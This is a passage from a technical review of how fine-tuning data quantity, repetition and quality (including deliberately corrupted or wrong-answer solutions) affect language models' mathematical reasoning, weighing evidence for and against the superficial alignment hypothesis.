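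An overall accuracy curve also hides differences between easy and hard problems. As the fine-tuning data grew from 7,500 to 2.1 million examples, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 80.8% on the easiest MATH problems and from 2.5% to 21.5% on the hardest. Accuracy on the easy problems was approaching a ceiling, while most of the improvement on the hard ones was still to come. A benchmark score averages over many such curves, so there is little reason to expect it to follow a simple formula exactly.

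With enough fine-tuning data, an advantage from specialised pretraining can disappear. One of the three base models, DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, had received extra pretraining on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text. After 7,500 fine-tuning examples, it scored 37.8% on middle-level problems against Mistral-7B's 15.1%, but after 2.5 million, Mistral-7B led by 60.7% to 58.7%. The curves of different models never crossed in the 2024 scaling experiment, but that experiment stopped at 10,000 examples.

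Variety seems to matter as much as difficulty. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues kept the same training questions and added more correct solutions generated by their fine-tuned models. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with its own solutions, and to 49.3% with solutions pooled from several models. The number of distinct solutions predicted the gain better than the total number did, so the number of examples is a crude measure of how much data a model has received.

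Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, compared ways of generating more questions from 2,000 web documents. When they rephrased existing questions, or rewrote them from the viewpoint of different imagined people, accuracy levelled off before the set reached 300,000 questions. When they recombined mathematical concepts from the documents into new questions, accuracy kept rising over the same range. Both sets of runs used Llama-3.1-8B, so the early plateau came from the data rather than the model.

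### A power law in the errors

In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on between 100,000 and 7.4 million synthetic problems. The last increase, from 3.2 million to 7.4 million problems, still raised MATH accuracy from 54.3% to 60.0% for the 3B model and from 66.1% to 71.3% for the 8B model.

Most work on scaling laws fits the error rate rather than accuracy. There, a power law usually means that errors shrink towards a floor as data grows, so the curve never predicts an impossible score. Raghavendra and colleagues use the same term for a curve on which accuracy rises without limit. The two kinds of power law behave quite differently at large dataset sizes, although both can describe parts of one S-curve. Far to the right of the S-curve's midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks approximately as a power of the dataset size, D.

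A plain power law with a floor fitted the 3B model's errors badly. A modified version, the rectified scaling law, worked much better:

error = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

Here D is the amount of fine-tuning data in tokens, E is the floor, and B and β are fitted constants. The extra term, D_l, represents the relevant knowledge the model already has from pretraining. When D_l is large, the error starts low, and D^β must also be large to make much difference. The formula therefore expresses the Alibaba group's finding that better base models gain less from a given amount of data. It also builds in a middle position on superficial alignment, in which pretraining gives the model a head start and fine-tuning continues along the same curve.

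The fitted curves correctly predicted the scores at 7.4 million examples, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Extrapolated to 4 trillion tokens, nearly 900 times the largest training set, the curves predict 83.2% for the 8B model and 84.4% for the 3B model. It would be odd for the smaller model to finish ahead, so these ceilings are probably artefacts of extrapolating too far.

### The same examples with two base models

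*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the plateau depends on the base model. The researchers fine-tuned two models on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and measured average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the best score each model reached with each training set. The set of 102,000 solutions is a random sample, while other researchers had selected the set of 1,000 for quality.

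| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.1% | 24.2% |
| 102,000 | 75.7% | 53.6% |
| 889,000 | 77.7% | 67.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 27.4 points from the first 1,000 examples and only 3.6 from the next 888,000, which is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. For Llama-3.2-3B, 1,000 examples were far too few. Its scores rise by about 4.4 points per doubling of the data between 1,000 and 102,000 examples and by about 4.5 after that. They therefore lie almost exactly on a log-linear curve, though three data points are weak evidence for any shape. Only Qwen's curve flattened early, even though both models had the same examples available. However, the models differ in size as well as in pretraining, and the larger sets came with many more training steps.

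For Qwen2.5-7B, the extra examples matter somewhat more when reinforcement learning follows. The researchers estimated the score the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning after each fine-tuning set. The highest estimates were about 77% after 1,000 examples, 79.7% after 102,000 and 84.0% after 889,000. The largest set had added very little to the fine-tuned score, but it raised the estimated ceiling about 7 points above that of the 1,000-example set. These estimates are noisy, and those for different checkpoints of the 889,000-example run range from 80.1% to 84.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning did almost nothing to make up for missing examples. The best scores Ding and colleagues actually measured after reinforcement learning were 25.0% with the smallest set and 70.4% with the largest.

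### Software agents and reinforcement learning

Similar curves appear outside mathematics. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model to act as an agent that explores a code repository, edits files and runs tests. As the training set grew from zero to 60,000 samples, the share of 500 real software issues the model resolved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. They describe the growth as logarithmic, with a plateau beginning beyond 48,000 samples. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 61.4%.

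That plateau is uncertain. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 samples is only a third of a doubling, so even a curve that added 5 points per doubling would rise by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the 2.2-point standard error of a score near 58% on 500 issues. It is also unclear whether the 60,000 samples include repeats. Song and colleagues list 12,567 recorded solutions in their final training set and trained for five passes, which comes to about 63,000. If the samples do include repeats, the curve levelled off during the fourth pass through the same data, which would be little evidence of the value of new examples. The curve also doesn't begin from a base model, because their starting model had already learned to follow instructions.

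The shape of the curve is also uncertain in reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a log-linear curve and an S-curve to the scores from the first 200 training steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the other copy's average score flattened as the S-curve predicted.

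Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why the fits are so similar. In their simplified model of training, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes valid strategies more likely. Both curves then approximate the true one over a limited range. The error grows with the square of the range's width, and they calculate that it stays below 1% for ranges of up to 30%. Their result applies to reinforcement learning and uses computation rather than the number of examples, so it doesn't carry over directly to the 2024 experiment. But fitted accuracy for Llama-3-8B on mathematics spans only 26 points in that experiment, and different curves can also fit similarly well over such a short range.

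Qwen3-14B-Base is the newest base model in these experiments, but all the supervised fine-tuning curves above start from models released in 2024 or earlier. If later models resemble Qwen2.5-7B more than Llama-3.2-3B, their curves on familiar mathematics will probably flatten sooner, and researchers will need harder tasks to see a long rise.

### What "no early plateau" requires

To show that performance doesn't saturate early, it is enough to show that accuracy is clearly higher with several thousand examples than with several hundred, once the model has learned the format. The curve doesn't have to be an exact power law. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B gained 23.5 points between 940 and 7,500 real examples, and the standard error of that difference is under 2 points. A power law, a line and an S-curve can all describe such a gain, and all three contradict the claim that a small number of examples saturates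 performance on this task. That claim would still be wrong if accuracy reached a ceiling only after hundreds of thousands of examples.

However, the range and the base model matter. The claim that mathematics does not saturate early is true of Llama-3.2-3B but nearly false of Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmarks. The size of the test matters too, because saturation means that further gains are too small to measure. The 3.6 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from its last 888,000 examples are detectable on a test of more than 2,000 problems, but would be indistinguishable from noise on 100 questions, the size of the multi-hop test in the 2024 experiment. A curve that is still rising with each doubling of the data can also look flat on a linear axis.

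Gains between a few hundred and a few thousand examples may be better evidence against the hypothesis than gains from the largest training sets. The 7.4 million problems that Qin and colleagues used contain about 4.5 billion tokens, some 6,000 times as many as LIMA's fine-tuning set, so a defender could reasonably call training on them further pretraining in the form of questions and answers. That objection is weaker for a few thousand examples, provided that the extra examples, rather than the extra training steps, caused the gains.

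## More examples or more training steps

In the 2024 experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues trained each copy of a model for three passes through its dataset, so copies with more examples also received more updates (the small adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters). Accuracy could have risen because the model learned something new from the extra problems, or because it had more time to learn what it could have learned from the first hundred. Experiments from 2026 that held the number of updates fixed found both effects. Which one is larger depends on the kind of solution and on what the base model can already do.

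### What changes along the horizontal axis

The number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. For the 8B model on mathematics, this gives:

| Training problems | Batch size | Updates in three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 375 |
| 5,000 | 16 | about 940 |
| 7,500 | 16 | about 1,400 |

So the 75-fold increase in problems came with roughly nine times as many updates. The 70B models used larger batches, so their updates rose only from about 19 to about 176. Every run started at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and gradually lowered it to zero. A run of 150 updates could therefore change the model much less than a run of 1,400.

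Suppose 100 problems contain everything a model needs for the task, but the model takes 1,000 updates to learn it. The curve would rise between 150 and 1,000 updates even if every additional problem were a copy of one of the first 100.

Longer training helps on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model on the full training set for 100 epochs, and its single-attempt accuracy kept improving almost throughout, even though every epoch after the first repeated the same problems. The smallest runs in the 2024 experiment may also have been too short, since the untuned Llama-3-8B scores higher with five solved problems in its prompt than the fitted curve predicts after training on 100 examples.

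However, when Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect of data, they trained for 20 epochs at every dataset size, and accuracy still rose with the number of problems. Undertraining is a less likely explanation after 20 epochs than after three, so some of the rise on GSM8K probably comes from the extra problems.

### The same updates, spent on fewer examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of this trade-off in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of epochs. They could spend 51,200 updates on 51,200 examples seen once, or on 1,600 examples seen 32 times.

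The base models were Olmo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The training sets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, and each set contained all the smaller ones. The examples were long worked solutions by stronger models, on mathematics, coding and other requests. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of dataset size and number of epochs, each with its own learning-rate schedule. They tested the trained models on AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks after 51,200 updates.

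| Examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high with 1/32 of the examples. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit the run with 51,200 examples, so the settings did not favour this outcome.

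The gains stopped at about the point where a model had memorised its training set. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often the model's top prediction matched the next token of a training solution. For Olmo3-7B, this was 75.7% after one epoch, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. Further repetition brought no improvement, and the two Qwen models got worse.

The same table is also evidence that new examples help. With the same number of updates, Qwen3-4B scored 12.4% when trained on 400 examples and 29.1% when trained on 6,400. More examples helped as long as the model still saw each one several times. The experiment shows how best to use a limited amount of training, but it can't rule out further gains from the large set, because no one trained on all 51,200 examples for 32 epochs.

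In a second experiment, the researchers trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from one of two teacher models, Qwen3-8B or the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen3-8B, the best average score rose from 26.1% to 35.5% when they quadrupled the number of updates and let the datasets grow accordingly. With Qwen3-0.6B, it stayed at about 21%. Kopiczko and colleagues conclude that whether more data still helps depends on the teacher's quality. Longer training explains only part of the improvement with Qwen3-8B, since at the same 25,600 updates, 1,600 examples gave 35.5% and 800 gave 30.1%.

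They also sorted the stronger teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was right. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, Olmo3-7B scored as follows.

| Training solutions | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 29.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Right final answer | 23.4% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

The wrong solutions were at least as useful as the correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working more than answers. But the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, and seeing attempts at hard problems may be useful in itself.

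### Answers that never finish

Much of the improvement came from finishing. The researchers allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and after one epoch on 51,200 examples Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within that limit. After 32 epochs on 1,600 examples it finished 89%. An unfinished answer counts as wrong. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues published a breakdown of 792 answers from each of three runs:

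| Examples × epochs | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 12,800 × 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy on GPQA tripled, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the gain clearly came mainly from finishing more often. If the first model finished mainly the easier questions, there may also be some real improvement on the harder ones that doesn't show in the last column.

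This is a problem for the usual test of superficial alignment, which assumes that a model learns a format from a few examples, so any later gain must be something deeper. Finishing its reasoning and stating an answer looks like a matter of format, but after training on 51,200 demonstrations, Olmo3-7B still failed to do this three times out of four and needed repeated training on the same demonstrations.

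The unfinished answers also complicate the use of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which researchers often use to detect new abilities. For Olmo3-7B, average pass@k (with 16 samples for AIME and 4 for GPQA) rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. This rise is weaker evidence than usual that the model can solve problems that had been out of its reach, because a model that often reaches the length limit before finishing will fail some problems on every attempt even if it could have solved them. On the short solutions of GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that pass@100 instead peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became less varied.

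That contrast is a reason to be cautious about applying the 2026 result to the 2024 curves. A GSM8K solution is a few lines long, so few answers should be cut off by the length limit. The 2024 experiment also trained on each example three times, whereas the weakest 2026 runs trained on each one once, and the 2026 benchmarks are far harder than grade-school arithmetic. Slow learning probably explains part of the GSM8K curve, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

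### Other comparisons at equal training

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the advantage of repetition with long mathematics solutions and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Each run lasted 640 updates.

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
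| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The runs in the last two rows had the same number of updates and epochs, and the one with the larger dataset scored higher. The margin on AIME is little more than one problem out of 30, but the larger dataset also gave higher scores on the three other reasoning benchmarks. The larger batches may also have helped, since the model processed eight times as many examples in total.

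Ren and colleagues also looked at what models write early in training. Responses at first became very long, with models repeatedly trying unproductive approaches, and then shortened as accuracy recovered. A model may therefore fail to finish because it hasn't found an approach that works, rather than because it hasn't learned how to stop. If so, learning to finish a response partly involves learning to reason.

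A year earlier, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) had reported the same pattern at equal compute. Training for one epoch on more data typically gave visibly lower scores than training for a few epochs on less, and the one-epoch model still scored lower after reinforcement learning.

Repetition works less well when solutions are compressed. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic word problems resembling GSM8K and compared training on 384,000 problems seen once with training on 6,000 seen 64 times. The advantage of distinct problems was larger when solutions packed two operations into each step than when they wrote out every operation. When solutions left out some operations, 64 passes through the 6,000 problems gave worse results than a single pass. The test problems were longer than any in training, so a model that had only memorised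 its examples would have done badly. GSM8K solutions mostly write out their steps, so they are closer to the case where distinct problems had the smallest advantage.

In all 12 of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons, training on 10,000 examples gave better predictions of held-out responses than training for twice as many epochs on 5,000. This is weak evidence against Kopiczko and colleagues, because prediction of held-out text is a poor guide to task performance here. O'Neill and colleagues found that predictions got worse after about two epochs, while the quality of the models' work on the task held steady or improved up to eight. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw the two measures diverge.

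*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence in favour of new examples. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base for 140 updates each, with 32 examples per update. The first copy was trained on 579 worked solutions, repeated about eight times each. The second was trained on 4,480 solutions, each to a different problem and used once. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, but with a different correct solution almost every time a problem was repeated. Comparing the third copy with the other two separates the effect of having few problems from the effect of repeating the same text.

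On competition mathematics, which the base model already solved 94.7% of the time, all three copies ended at about 95%. Sheikh then chose a task that the base model almost never managed, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens:

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 579 problems, same solutions repeated | 37.9% |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 58.1% |
| 4,480 problems, once each | 66.3% |

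With the number of updates fixed, more varied data added 28 points, 20 of which came from new solutions to the same problems. So a model can learn something from new examples that it doesn't learn from repetition, at least when it has yet to learn the procedure. But this is one synthetic task, and Sheikh trained only a small set of added parameters. The base model could also do most such multiplications when it had 8,192 tokens, so what it lacked was a compact way of doing them.

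Models with equal scores can also differ in how well they keep those scores after further training. After one more epoch of training on everyday instructions, the copy that had trained repeatedly on the same mathematics solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0% on mathematics, while the other two lost nothing.

### What a clean test needs

The argument against superficial alignment is that more examples help, so the examples must supply a missing skill. This inference fails if more training steps on the same problems would have helped as much. A hundred word problems contain very little mathematics, so a model that reached 62% on GSM8K by training on them repeatedly would have to be drawing mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

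The hypothesis also allows for repetition, because its corollary limits the number of examples but not how often a model sees them. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on its 1,000 examples for 15 epochs and chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth. Training for three epochs on a small set is a stricter test than the one LIMA passed.

A clean test on GSM8K would vary the number of examples and the number of updates independently. With a batch size of 16, 1,400 updates amount to three epochs on 7,500 problems, about 22 on 1,000, or about 225 on 100. Researchers would train on each set for several lengths of time, until accuracy stops rising, and compare the best scores. They would tune the learning rate separately for each set size, because a rate that suits three epochs may work badly over 225. They would also repeat each run with different random seeds and count unfinished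 answers separately from wrong ones. Further runs with new solutions to the same 100 or 1,000 problems would show whether the model benefits from new problems or only from fresh text.

If training on 1,000 problems eventually matched training on 7,500, the gains in the upper part of the 2024 curve would come mostly from longer training. If the full set stayed well ahead after every run had levelled off, the additional problems would have contributed something that the first 1,000 could not. Sheikh's multiplication task gives some reason to expect that a weak base model would still benefit from the additional problems, while the flat scores on competition mathematics suggest that a strong one would not.

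## Formatting errors and reasoning errors

A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reply that the models in the 2024 experiment were still learning the format, whether it was extra examples or extra updates that raised their accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to rule this out by sorting the models' wrong answers. They concluded that formatting errors level off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors keep falling. Their conclusion about formatting is fairly solid, but the one about reasoning is weaker than their correlations suggest, partly because writing out a solution in steps is both a format and a way of reasoning.

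### How GPT-4o sorted the mistakes

The researchers compared four versions of Llama-3-8B on each task: the untuned model and copies tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They also charted the mistakes of Llama-3-70B. They had GPT-4o check only the wrong answers, separately for each kind of error, so one answer could be counted under several kinds.

| Error | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions |
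|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Lacks an explanation followed by a delimiter and the final answer | Jumps to the answer without working in steps |
| Arithmetic | Contains a miscalculation | Not checked |
| Reasoning | Misunderstands the problem or takes a faulty step, arithmetic aside | Contains an incorrect intermediate step |

Formatting errors dropped sharply with the first 100 examples, while other kinds kept falling as the training set grew. The researchers correlated each kind of error with the total number of mistakes across the versions of Llama-3-8B. For reasoning errors, r² was 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multi-hop questions, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for formatting errors. (An r² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line.) The researchers took this as evidence that better reasoning drives the gains, and suggested that the superficial alignment hypothesis may hold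 only for style and formatting.

### Weaknesses in the correlations

Each correlation is based on four points. By the usual approximation, a 95% interval for an r² of 0.98 from four independent points runs from about 0.35 to almost 1, and for 0.93 it runs from about zero to almost 1. The difference between the two mathematics figures therefore means very little.

Reasoning errors are also included in the total number of errors that the researchers correlated them with. If GPT-4o had marked every wrong answer as a reasoning error, r² would have been exactly 1, whatever the models had learned. The mathematics prompt adds to this concern because it described each response as incorrect before asking GPT-4o to look for faulty reasoning.

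An r² of 0.93 is oddly high for a kind of error that had stopped falling. Going by the fitted curve and the one published score, Llama-3-8B got about 850 test problems wrong after 100 examples, 706 after 1,000 and 500 after the full set. If formatting errors had fallen once, after the first 100 examples, and then stayed level, r² could be no higher than about 0.83, even if the untuned model had failed every problem. Formatting errors in mathematics therefore probably kept falling, though this could be only because there were fewer wrong answers to check.

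GPT-4o was the only grader, and it isn't especially reliable. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a study of models that grade mathematical reasoning, human assessors accepted GPT-4o's verdict and explanation for only 66.8% of solution steps. A constant error rate would leave the downward trend intact, but GPT-4o might judge a tidy solution more leniently than the rambling output of an untuned model. The formatting check is less vulnerable to this because it is easy to see whether an answer follows a delimiter.

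Looking only at wrong answers misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. This probably matters little on grade-school problems. Human annotators for *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find mistakes in solutions, found a faulty step in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems.

In the multi-hop category, a "reasoning error" could be a failure of memory, because the models had to recall the facts and GPT-4o compared their intermediate steps with the correct ones. A model that split the question about *Kiss and Tell* correctly but named the wrong actress would have made a "reasoning error". Even if every error were marked correctly, a fall in reasoning errors would not show whether a model had acquired a skill or begun to use an existing one more consistently.

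### Surface format, procedure and content

The two formatting checks measured different things. In mathematics, GPT-4o checked for an explanation, a delimiter and an answer. On multi-hop questions, it checked whether the response worked in steps. Working in steps can change the answer. Cobbe and colleagues' model, for example, solved about four times as many GSM8K problems when it wrote out its solutions. Calling both "format" makes the hypothesis look trivially true or plainly false, depending on which one the reader has in mind.

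It helps to separate three aspects of a worked solution:

- **Surface format** is what an editor could change in a finished solution without altering any step, such as the delimiter, the tone or the choice of words.
- **Procedure** is a way of working that carries over to other problems, such as splitting a question into parts, checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.
- **Content** is what the solution states about this particular problem, including its facts, its numbers and its choice of which quantities to combine.

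In the solution about Natalia's clips, the delimiter before 72 is surface format. Working out each unknown month before adding the months is procedure. The statement that May's sales were half of 48, or 24, is content. A solution can fail in one of these while the others are fine, so researchers can damage one aspect of the training examples and see what a model still learns. The separation isn't perfect. For example, shuffling a solution's steps also leaves some of its statements without support.

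### Damaging one aspect at a time

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often revisits its earlier steps. They then fine-tuned other copies of Qwen on damaged versions of these solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

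| Training solutions | Mainly affects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | | 66.3% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | Surface format | 63.0% |
| Wrong final answers | Content | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | Content | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | Content | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | Procedure | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | Procedure | 49.5% |
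| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | Procedure and content | 44.5% |

(The researchers print an average of 56.7% for the untuned model, but its four scores average 54.2%, the figure they use elsewhere.)

They conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The large drops do support the claim about structure. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with an expression like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned the wording of careful reasoning without the procedure, and its accuracy was barely above that of the untuned model.

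The claim about content is too strong. Training on solutions with wrong answers produced about a quarter less gain than training on correct ones, although most of that difference comes from three of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Randomising every digit destroyed the model's mathematical ability. Randomising 70% of them did much less harm, likely because the correct digit was still the most common one. If replacements were random, it appeared about 37% of the time in any given place, against 7% for each alternative. The model could therefore still learn from the numbers, or at least training did little to make it unlearn what it knew.

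Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training and solved 84.8% of one benchmark's problems before the experiment. This matters because a model that can already do the arithmetic doesn't need to learn it from examples.

### How wrong the solutions can be

A solution with a wrong answer usually contains much correct work. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined ten wrong-answer solutions by Google's Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Sorting solutions by their final answer is therefore a crude way to separate good content from bad.

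This helps explain the results in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They had a small model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned separate copies of several Qwen and Llama models on each set. Training only on the solutions with wrong answers kept 94.7% of the gain on mathematics benchmarks.

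The models also weren't simply copying their training answers. After training on wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of those same problems, compared with 36.4% after training on right answers and about 13% before any training. Yu and colleagues conclude that such examples mainly teach a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. Consistent with this, larger models gained about as much from problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as from a random selection.

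To test truly bad content, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the mixture. Its best accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

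The untuned model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training on thoroughly flawed solutions made it worse. Content also mattered on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 34 to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16 to 21% after training on incorrect ones.

Two smaller comparisons disagree on whether filtering out flawed solutions helps. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3%. But the filtered set was less than half the size and had lost most of the long attempts at hard problems. *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that solutions with right answers but wrong intermediate steps impair a model, and that removing them raises accuracy. These results only partly conflict, because filtering by final answer and filtering by step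 remove different solutions.

### Wording affects accuracy too

On GSM8K, Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of 594 solutions. The model's best accuracy was 39% with human-written solutions, 59% with Gemma-2-27B solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, and 58% with Gemma-2-27B solutions that ended in a right answer. The human solutions were correct, so their content can't explain a 20-point deficit.

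The researchers think that text written by a language model is easier for the student model to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write itself. They had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions to MATH problems without adding details. Gemma-2-9B scored 30% after training on the originals and 37% after training on the paraphrases. If the paraphrases kept every step, the change in surface format raised the score on a mathematics test.

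This complicates the 2024 argument because Raghavendra and colleagues trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Part of the rise in their curve for the closely related Llama-3-8B may come from the model slowly adjusting to unfamiliar wording, which a check for delimiters would not detect.

Larger changes in presentation can have larger effects. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the MATH training solutions as general rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the role of each quantity. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 30.6% on a MATH test before training, 23.4% after training on ordinary worked solutions and 39.4% after training on the rules. The mathematics in both training sets came from the same source, but the rules include conditions that worked solutions often leave implicit, so the two sets differed in more than wording.

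### The form of reasoning without the substance

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used Countdown to test whether a model benefits from examples that merely look like reasoning, as it should if surface format were enough. With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%. Qwen often checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts, which Llama rarely did.

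The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on different kinds of examples before the reinforcement learning. Solutions that showed checking and backtracking brought it up to the Qwen model's level, and worked equally well when every solution was incorrect. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at 30 to 35%. In this case the gain came from the procedure shown in the fine-tuning examples. Their surface format and correctness made almost no difference, although the reinforcement learning that followed did reward correct answers.

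To remove the advantage of pretraining, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used synthetic grade-school problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Some models trained on scrambled solutions, and others on solutions taken from unrelated problems.

| Training solutions | Problems of up to 15 operations, as in training | Problems of 20 operations |
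|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Models that always wrote out the solution to some other problem scored 81.7%, slightly below models that gave only the answer, so the irrelevant solutions didn't help. On the longer problems, both scored close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Lightly scrambled solutions did help, presumably because most of the solution was still intact. Without pretraining to draw on, the models needed examples that contained relevant work.

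Training on valid solutions didn't guarantee valid reasoning. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid solution was 0.5% on problems of 15 operations and 31.6% on problems of 23. Over half of those invalid solutions at 23 operations contained no error that was visible without comparing the solution with the problem. Correct answers are thus much poorer evidence of sound reasoning when problems are harder than those in training.

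### Reinforcement learning after corrupted examples

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate form from reasoning on GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on GSM8K solutions with mistakes inserted by a program. The program changed one equation, for example by replacing multiplication with division, and carried the wrong result through to the end. In some versions, only the working or only the final answer was wrong. The researchers varied the kind of mistake, its position and the share of corrupted solutions to produce 361 training sets, including one with no corruption.

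They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the full, uncorrupted GSM8K problems, sampling eight solutions to a problem at a time and reinforcing those that scored best. The scores below are pass@2, which allows two attempts at each problem.

| Fine-tuning examples | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
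| GSM8K solutions, every one corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong one-line sums | | 69.30% |

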